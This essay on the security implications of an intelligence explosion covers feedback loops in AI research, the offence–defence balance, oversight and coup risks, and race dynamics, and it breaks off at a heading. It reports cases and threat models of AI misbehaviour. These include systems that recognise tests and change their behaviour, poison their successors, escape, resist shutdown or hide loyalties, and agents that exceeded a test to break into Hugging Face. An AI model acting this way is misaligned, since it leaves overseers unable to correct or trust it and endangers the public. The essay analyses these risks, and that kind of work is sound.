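# The security implications of an intelligence explosion and the case for an integrated response

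## What an intelligence explosion is

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI) progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of building better ones. Advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, but it also matters for security because states plan their defence expecting rivals to grow stronger slowly enough for others to notice and respond. Strategists and AI researchers have proposed that states could prepare by trying to stay ahead of their rivals, deterring them from breaking ahead, agreeing with them on limits, or making their own societies better able to absorb shocks. Some argue that none of these measures would work without the others.

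### Good's argument

The classic statement comes from Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Good gave talks on the subject in 1962 and 1963 and published his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It runs as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it is far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
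2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than any person at designing machines.
4. It could design machines better than itself, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

Most of the difficulty lies in the fourth step. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left the repetition implicit. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, spelled it out. If people build a machine that designs machines better than they do, it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, which includes the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor. Each machine could therefore surpass the last, but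 the size of each improvement remains open. If the first successor were 10% better, the next 1% and the next 0.1%, progress would soon level off.

Chalmers also set out the argument's assumptions. It assumes that intelligence exists and can be meaningfully compared across systems, and a critic can deny either. It also assumes that each system will use its ability to create others. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could keep that from happening, so someone can accept every step of Good's reasoning and still hold that people could choose to stop the process.

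Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage omits this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces it. Researchers now discuss the failure of that condition as loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Good still favoured building the machine, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

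### AGI and superintelligence

Good's ultraintelligent machine is now called superintelligence, which means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower threshold, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people.

Authors define these thresholds differently, which causes much confusion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires only that a system match the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence in that report, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology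 of 2010. AlphaGo, DeepMind's superhuman program for the board game Go, does not qualify because its skill covers a single domain. Even a system that did qualify would face the limits that physics and the theory of computation place on any intelligence.

### From one machine to a workforce

Good imagined a single machine of exceptional ability, while current accounts tend to begin with many AI systems that do research about as well as people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop. The paper has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several universities. In the loop, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, meaning all the useful research labour that people and machines supply together. The larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. The loop can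 run without AGI, as long as the systems are good at AI research.

Such a workforce would run on compute, the hardware used to train and operate AI systems. The largest stocks belong to or serve the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems of their time, currently including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Because the most capable systems keep improving, lawmakers who want a fixed threshold have to choose a number. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

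Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to run AI systems equivalent to about 20 million researchers, with a possible error of a factor of ten in either direction. Frontier developers currently employ thousands. The estimate divides the 10 trillion or so tokens (fragments of words) that OpenAI could generate per day by the roughly 500,000 that models produced on a set of AI research tasks, in runs of up to eight hours, or about a researcher's working day. It assumes that AI systems reach expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems do, and neither is certain.

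Adding researchers is different from improving them, however. If a developer halves the compute that a system needs, it can run twice as many copies on the same chips, but each copy is no cleverer. Ord points out that several mathematical models of an intelligence explosion describe only this kind of gain, and that "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name. The distinction matters if, as Chan and colleagues suggest, even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius.

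Chip design involves similar feedback, since better chips run better software for designing chips. This isn't considered an explosion because people still do much of the work in each round, which limits how much better tools can speed up the next. As AI systems take over more AI research (they already write most of the code at the leading companies), each improvement speeds up a larger share of the work that produces the next.

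Not every loop of this kind would produce an explosion. Ord uses the broader term "recursive self-improvement" for any process in which AI helps build better AI, even if people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion by exponential growth in AI capabilities. One problem is that important inputs to AI already grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines investment in chips, better chips and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold each year. Chan and colleagues instead compare progress with its earlier pace, and call it an explosion when advances that would have taken years take months or less. They leave a precise test for its onset to future work.

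Chalmers uses the older word "singularity" for Good's process in general. The word has a stricter meaning in mathematics, a point at which some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time, and Ord doubts that anyone who works on these models expects AI to reach such a point.

### Three routes

The loop can run through different parts of the AI industry. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three routes by how much of the supply chain AI takes over.

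In a software-driven explosion, AI systems improve only algorithms, data and code, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. For example, they might find a training method that reaches the same skill level with less compute, or generate better training data for other systems. In a broader explosion, AI systems also develop better chips, which human-run factories then produce. In the broadest kind, AI systems and robots work across the whole industrial chain, building the chip factories, the equipment inside them and the power plants that supply them, so the number of chips grows along with their quality.

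The software feedback loop is the fastest because it has the shortest generation time, Ord's term for how long one trip around the loop takes. When an AI system finds a better algorithm, its developer can run the new code on existing computers almost immediately. Some improvements take longer, since training a leading model from scratch can require three months or more. But a new chip has to be manufactured, tested and installed before it contributes anything, and a new factory takes longer still. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the lead time for high-tech factories and power plants at around one to three years, excluding permit delays. Their example of an exceptionally quick project, Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, took ten months.

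A software-driven explosion would be the fastest route, but it would also reach its limit soonest because it relies on existing chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that hardware would eventually constrain it. They think expansion of the whole industrial chain would start slowly but could continue until natural resources ran short. One route could also lead to another if AI systems made more capable by software improvements went on to design chips and plan factories.

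Some routes to an intelligence explosion would be much easier for outsiders to notice than others. Satellites can photograph a chip factory or a power plant under construction. But a software-driven explosion could take place inside existing data centres, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders being able to tell.

### Faster technology and faster industry

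A jump in AI capabilities is distinct from faster progress in medicine, weapons or manufacturing, which might come later or to a lesser degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse use two further terms for these wider changes. A technology explosion is a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress, perhaps enough to fit a century of advances into a decade. An industrial explosion is a rapid and sustained increase in the growth of physical production. This could happen if AI and robots replaced almost all skilled human labour, because factories could then build more factories without waiting for workers.

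Both would require more than capable AI. Research depends on laboratories and experiments, and a trial of a new drug has to wait for human bodies to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge these limits but think they would hold back some fields far more than others. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could move quickly, since much of their research consists of reasoning and simulation, while particle physics and drug development could lag behind. Chan and colleagues are more guarded and consider it possible that even AI superior to people in general would not speed up technology very much, because experiments, regulation and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

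A country could therefore have superintelligence for some time while its hospitals, roads and tanks stayed much the same. Cyber operations are the obvious exception, because their weapons are software. AI progress and physical change are also less separate in the widest of the three routes, where growth in chip and electricity production feeds back into AI.

### Five concepts from security studies

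Proposals for dealing with an intelligence explosion borrow much of their vocabulary from international relations. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by convincing it that the act would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to succeed. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each kept nuclear-armed submarines at sea so that neither could expect to escape retaliation by destroying the other's weapons in a surprise attack. A deterrent threat works only if the opponent knows which act would trigger it and believes the other side would carry it out.

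A balance of power exists when no state is strong enough to dominate the rest. States often preserve it by joining forces against the strongest. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia often quarrelled, but they combined to defeat Napoleon's France. At the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815, they redrew Europe's borders, hoping to prevent any single power from dominating the continent again.

A state's efforts to protect itself can alarm other states, whose response then leaves everyone less safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build defences around Moscow against incoming missiles. American planners saw these defences as a threat to their ability to retaliate, and responded partly by putting several warheads on a single missile. This could happen without either government wanting a war. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that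 limited missile defences.

The danger of such a rivalry depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy a technology makes attack compared with defence. This balance can shift in either direction. In the fifteenth century, cannon broke through the high stone walls that had protected towns for generations. Engineers responded with low, thick, angled ramparts, which made sieges slow and expensive again.

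A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Israel's government feared Iraq would use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had no such weapons at the time. A pre-emptive attack is a response to an enemy that seems set to strike within hours or days. Writers on AI do not always distinguish between the two. Chan and colleagues warn of "preemptive action" against a state that might use AI to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but the motive they describe, fear of what a rival will be able to do later, is preventive.

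## How a sudden rise in machine capability would change security

Dangerous technologies have usually spread slowly enough for governments to write rules, build defences and learn from early accidents. An intelligence explosion would take away much of that time, because it would speed up technology more than legislatures, factories or human thought. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last hundred years with all their inventions, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would face the same decisions with about a tenth of the time to think about them.

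Chan and colleagues identify three ways in which an intelligence explosion would add to the risks of advanced AI. Capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. People could lose oversight of AI research and, as a result, control of the systems it produces. The checks that stop one actor from dominating the rest could also erode, within and between countries. Fear between states needs separate treatment because it can do damage even if no state gains a real lead. Each of these effects depends on conditions that might not hold.

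### Threats that outrun defences

AI that speeds up the design of weapons will usually speed up the design of defences too. Defenders can still fall behind after the design stage if the defence needs far more slow physical work than the attack.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but once someone releases a virus, it copies itself and spreads without further effort from the attacker. Defenders have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one person at a time.

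Vaccine design caused very little of the delay in protecting people from COVID-19. Moderna settled on the genetic sequence for its vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December, after trials on tens of thousands of volunteers, and vaccinating most adults took many more months. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. Some of the remaining delay was administrative. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

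The order in which capabilities arrive could widen the gap. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI models skilled in biology appearing before their developers have good safeguards against misuse.

Attackers face physical obstacles too. They have to grow a pathogen, keep it alive and find a way to spread it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 and is not known to have infected anyone. If such laboratory work remains difficult, better designs will help attackers less than the comparison with vaccines suggests. But part of what the sect lacked was expertise, which a capable AI system could supply. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that biology currently favours attack but thinks new technology could conceivably shift the advantage to defenders (quoted in *You don't understand the offense-defense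 balance pt 1*).

Cyber conflict is different because both sides work mostly in software. Chan and colleagues think that cyber threats and defences could keep pace, and there is some reason to expect defenders to gain in the end. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled both sides investing more in searching for undiscovered software flaws. In their model, growing investment favours the attacker at low levels and the defender at high levels.

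In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability p. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those it finds and the defender misses, which average 100 × p × (1 − p). If p is 10%, the attacker has 9 usable flaws. At 50% it has 25, so better tools for both sides have helped the attacker. At 90% the number is back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1, because the defender finds nearly everything.

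The calculation assumes that defenders repair flaws as soon as they find them, but many can't. A hospital may rely on an old scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates its software, or have to wait weeks until it can safely switch a system off. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such human organisational processes could slow defenders even when AI does the technical work. The transition to AI-assisted defence could therefore be dangerous even if the end result is safer than today.

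### The example of cryptography

Events in 2026 gave an example of how quickly AI can find a weakness and how slowly institutions replace the systems it affects. Cryptography protects bank payments, software updates and military communications by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a secret key. If someone built a large quantum computer, it could solve the problems behind much of today's cryptography. Governments have therefore begun to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses problems that should resist such a machine. Several of the new US standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

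In July, Anthropic researchers used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to find a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key in the smallest version of HAWK from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that the result affected no system in use.

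A second discovery concerned standards that organisations are already adopting. On 16 November, Anthropic sent several outside cryptographers a collection of results on lattices. The most prominent was a new quantum algorithm for attacking structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them efficient to use. The running time of an exponential attack on a problem of size n grows roughly like 2^n. The new algorithm is quasi-polynomial, so its running time grows more like n^(log n), far more slowly for large n.

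The cryptographers concluded that this was not a serious break. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), explains that the advantage appears as the individual components of a lattice get larger. The two US standards concerned, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep each component at size 256 and gain security by adding more components. Against the smallest versions of these standards, the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes it much worse than known methods. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten a practical system.

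Within days, on 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the agencies did not identify the discoveries. The NSA referred to several companies and left its guidance on lattice standards unchanged, so the warning may well have concerned something other than Anthropic's lattice work. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. The next day NIST (2026), the agency that sets the US standards, expressed continued confidence in them and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the move. Experts interviewed by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption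 warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly.

An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish replacing old cryptography, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most valuable systems. They have to find every place where they use it, and some of it is in hardware that they will also have to replace. The gap between 60 hours and four to nine years illustrates the problem. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and an algorithm installed in 2030 can't protect a message that someone copied in 2026.

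Organisations are moving to lattice standards just as Anthropic's results lower long-term confidence in structured lattices, so some may have to move again. CIRG therefore recommends systems that let engineers swap algorithms quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any single algorithm.

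The case is also encouraging in some ways. The new lattice attack needs a large quantum computer, so attackers cannot use it until one is built. Other results in Anthropic's collection strengthened the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which could serve as a fallback. The company also gave cryptographers two weeks to study its findings before publishing them, whereas a foreign intelligence service with the same model would have had strong reasons to keep them secret.

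### Losing oversight of AI research

Frontier developers are handing AI research over to AI systems in stages. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, in which the share of its research and development that AI systems complete with only general direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Each stage can make commercial sense, since the systems work quickly and around the clock. But it also removes people from work in which they used to notice faults.

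The loss of oversight would happen gradually. An engineer who writes training code sees strange results as they come up, while a manager who reads a weekly summary sees only what it includes. An engineer who stops writing this code eventually gets out of practice, and new recruits may never acquire the skill. The company can ask AI systems to check one another's work, but Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of this kind an unsolved problem and note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. One reason, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), is that leading AI systems can often recognise a test and sometimes adapt their behaviour to it.

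Faults in AI systems matter more when the systems do AI research than when they do most other work, because they would be building their own successors. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals other than those its developers intended, could influence the code or training data of the next system so that the flaw carries over. Chan and colleagues call this "poisoning" the successor. The misaligned system could also escape from the company's computers. After several generations, developers might be searching for a fault that began in a system they had already retired.

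A system could resist correction even if nobody built it to do so. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and one of Chan's co-authors, explains in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security* that almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and gains money, computers or influence. A capable planner would therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown and seek these resources, whatever its goal.

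Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40% saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. In a review of the evidence that same year, Rose Hadshar concluded that it is hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's survival or that it poses none.

AI agents have already exceeded limits that their operators set. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in an internal cybersecurity test had gone beyond it and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. OpenAI and the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated, and Chan and colleagues describe no harm beyond the intrusion. This was a failure of containment but fell well short of a full loss of control, since OpenAI could still examine its agents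 and what they had done. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these are not known to have caused real-world harm.

People would be more likely to keep control if AI also sped up safety research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already found better solutions than human experts to one problem in that field. They also think AI could become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would leave more time to study it. Physical limits might also help, because the most capable systems need specialised chips, so an escaped copy would have few places to run.

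Each of these protections has a weak point. A developer can easily measure whether a new training method uses less compute, but has no comparable way to confirm that a system has no hidden flaws, especially if the system can detect that it is being tested. Safety research could therefore fall behind capabilities research even if AI does equal amounts of each. A software-driven explosion would also reduce the hardware a system needs, so escaped copies could run in more places as the explosion continued.

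### Seizing power with fewer people

Someone who wants to seize power needs other people to cooperate, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the opposition had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Even dictators have depended on soldiers to fight, officials to administer and workers to keep the economy running, which gives ordinary people some power over their rulers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a very small group, or even one person, could take over a country without winning many supporters, even in an established democracy.

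The most direct way for a leader to seize power would be to replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader. A president could procure military robots that obey only the president, and staff the ministries with AI systems that wouldn't leak information or resign. The president wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

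An AI system could also be secretly loyal to one person. A company executive with control over the training process might build a system that behaves normally in every test but serves the executive when an opportunity comes. If governments then bought that system to run their robots or write their software, the executive could use it to overthrow them. Automated AI research makes this easier to arrange and harder to discover, because fewer employees would see how the company trained its systems, and a secretly loyal system could build the same loyalty into its successor.

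Finally, a few people might have access to capabilities that nobody else could match, for example in weapons design, strategy, persuasion or cyber attack. A company always has its newest systems before the public does. This gives insiders a limited advantage at today's rate of progress, but during an intelligence explosion, a few months of private use could put them years ahead.

Companies would lose some of their internal checks in the same way. Researchers at a frontier developer can object to a plan, talk to journalists or quit, and their employer has to care because it can't build AI without them. If AI did the research, the employer would have less reason to care.

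Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, extend the argument to institutions in general. Courts, legislatures and rival companies can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor can't vastly outthink and outperform them. Bengio similarly argues that democracy depends on no single person being able to easily defeat a majority that can communicate and act together.

This argument is about incentives and dependence, and no coup of this kind has taken place. Such a coup would fail if the machines refused to take part. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law above any individual's orders, and an army of such systems might be harder to misuse than a human one, since nobody could bribe or frighten it. But outsiders would need a way to confirm what the developers had built, and secret loyalties would be designed to evade that inspection.

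Slow diffusion of AI can preserve checks on power or weaken them. If armies and ministries are slow to adopt AI, they will keep employing people who can refuse orders. Military procurement often takes many years, so this protection could be substantial, although it does little against a small group with exclusive access to superhuman strategy or cyber attack. But if AI capabilities spread slowly from the leading developer to everyone else, the checks get weaker.

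AI capabilities currently spread fairly fast. A May 2026 estimate cited by Chan and colleagues put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. Chan and colleagues think this spread could help preserve checks on power. But if progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Public access would have to speed up along with AI research to give the same protection.

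### Instability without a winner

Many writers worry that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. Whether it could is disputed, but relations between states might become more dangerous either way. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race for advanced AI would make the balance of power harder to judge, leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make governments fear being overtaken.

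During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could photograph each other's missile silos and count them. The military value of AI is much harder to assess because it depends on software that no satellite can see, and even developers' own tests measure its abilities imprecisely. Governments would have to guess at each other's strength, and their guesses would often differ.

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why such disagreements can lead to war. Fighting is costly, so two states that agree on who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Suppose they dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 15. If both believe the first state has a 60% chance of winning, it expects to gain 60 − 15 = 45 by fighting, and the second expects 40 − 15 = 25. Both would do better than war under many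 divisions of the territory, since the first needs only more than 45 and the second more than 25. But if each state believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 55 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

Uncertainty about AI could produce this kind of mutual optimism, and so could a hidden cyber intrusion. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

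A sudden rise in machine capability would leave less time to discover mistakes during a crisis. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasted 13 days. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if events had moved ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

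Leaders under such pressure may be tempted to let machines decide. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would do so. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that feared losing its deterrent might want a similar system. Automation could make some decisions more rational, but adversaries can manipulate current AI systems, which can also miss things a person would grasp intuitively.

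The fear of being overtaken could be the greatest danger. Some analysts worry that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops any missiles that survive a first strike. Fearon doubts this and expects that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent attacker. But if a government believes, even wrongly, that its weapons may soon be useless, it has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

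The same fear makes preventive attack tempting. A state that is roughly equal to its rival today may expect to be at the rival's mercy in a year. Even if the rival sincerely promised not to exploit its future strength, nothing would hold it to that promise. If power shifted slowly, the weaker state could look for allies, build up its forces or wait for the trend to reverse. A sudden shift would leave it with few options besides accepting its position or attacking. Taiwan adds to the danger because China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips.

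Rendall and colleagues also give several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI:

- Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and many leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.
- An attack might not work. It is unclear whether cyber attacks could stop a rival's AI programme.
- The United States and China both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to picture either bombing the other's data centres over what looks like harmless research.

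Disbelief in an intelligence explosion may keep states from going to war over AI, but it could quickly give way to alarm. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be especially likely to risk war if it became evident that the other side's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. The risk of nuclear retaliation would remain, but it did not stop Kennedy from confronting the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba.

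AI could also make relations between states more stable. It might help them monitor arms control agreements, or correct misjudgements leaders make under stress. Chan and colleagues note that gains in areas where defence has the advantage could reduce the danger, because states would have less to fear from a rival's progress. Spies might also copy advances so quickly that no one stayed ahead for long.

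Much depends on whether governments believe they are in a race. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if American leaders keep insisting that the race has begun.

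## The case for staying ahead of rivals

Many people who want the United States to win a race to superintelligence agree that racing is dangerous. They argue that someone will build superintelligence anyway, that whoever builds it first will shape the world for everyone else, and that it is safer if a democracy gets there first. They also want the democracy to be far enough ahead that it can use some of that lead time to work on safety.

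### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He begins with military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a US-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would do decades of military research in that time. Others dispute how large or lasting such an advantage would be.

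Aschenbrenner fears what a dictator would do with superintelligence at home as well as abroad, since an obedient robot army and police force could make a dictatorship permanent. He argues that because nobody knows which values are right, the leading power should be a society that can still notice and correct its mistakes. He says his case for an American lead doesn't depend on American values being better.

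The lead also matters for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems and still be in front. With a lead of only two months, it would probably not risk a pause.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty unrealistic at this stage. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and a cheater would have gained little by building a few more. A state that secretly broke an AI treaty, however, might gain a decisive lead within months. He would therefore have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer China a share of the benefits. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology.

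Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case and suggests that democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, mainly through tighter controls on chip exports. Anthropic argues that in a closer race, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also worries about safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 leading developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because the policies it supports would hold back its Chinese competitors.

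The paper puts the American lead at "at least several months", which is much closer to the two months Aschenbrenner considers dangerous than to the two years he wants. The United States would therefore have to extend its lead considerably before it could give up much of it.

### From essay to government policy

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, in secret and under military control.

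The Trump administration adopted the goal of winning without creating such a project. It published an AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025 and has promised to remove regulations it considers unnecessary obstacles. In September 2026, as calls for a slowdown grew, President Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay there. He declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, observes that treating technological primacy as a national security issue lets the administration oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

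However, the administration has not been consistent in its policy. It has allowed Nvidia to ship highly capable H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of a lead to work on safety, but Rendall and colleagues find that the administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### Companies or the state

People who want the United States to stay ahead disagree about who should do the work. Some would leave it to competing companies and keep regulation light. They expect competition to produce safety as a by-product, because customers avoid software that deletes their files or leaks their secrets, and a company that causes a serious accident loses business.

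In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal thinks that the American lead depends on rules that support innovation and on good relations between government and the leading developers. Most American funding for AI is private. Companies and investors put more than $109 billion into AI in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

Competition rewards companies for fixing faults that customers notice, but customers can't see whether a model has a hidden goal, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought the product. Anthropic's warning about rushed releases also counts against the market version of the argument, because Anthropic faces competitive pressure itself.

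Aschenbrenner expects the government to take over AGI development. He wrote that superintelligence would be the country's "most important national defense project", according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), and predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government could protect the research from foreign spies, which he considers urgent because China could otherwise steal the algorithms or trained models. It could also order every American developer to pause at once, whereas a company that paused alone would fall behind the others.

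A state project would also put a great deal of power in a few hands, and it would look more like a weapons programme to China. The government would need the cooperation of companies whose aims may differ from its own. Anthropic and the Pentagon have already fallen out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, even though American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. Segal warns that politicising relationships between the government and AI companies would slow innovation and damage foreign trust in American technology.

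### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues object that the United States could lose a race, that it could provoke a war by racing, and that people could lose control of AI no matter which country was ahead.

The United States could lose its lead because China has strengths of its own. Aschenbrenner notes that in about ten years China built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

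The danger of war is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. He expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start of the superintelligence era, and he hopes a generous offer would dissuade China from a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make that offer only once an American victory was clear, which is also when China would have the strongest motive for a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without such an attack. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it with acceptable losses.

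Racing makes loss of control more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for countries to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that governments afraid of falling behind could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control.

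Even developers that try to be careful will sometimes misjudge a system, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose ten developers independently assess whether a dangerous system is safe to build, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse as more developers enter the race.

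A large lead would reduce this last danger, as Aschenbrenner says, but only if the leading country used it for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

### Whether China is racing

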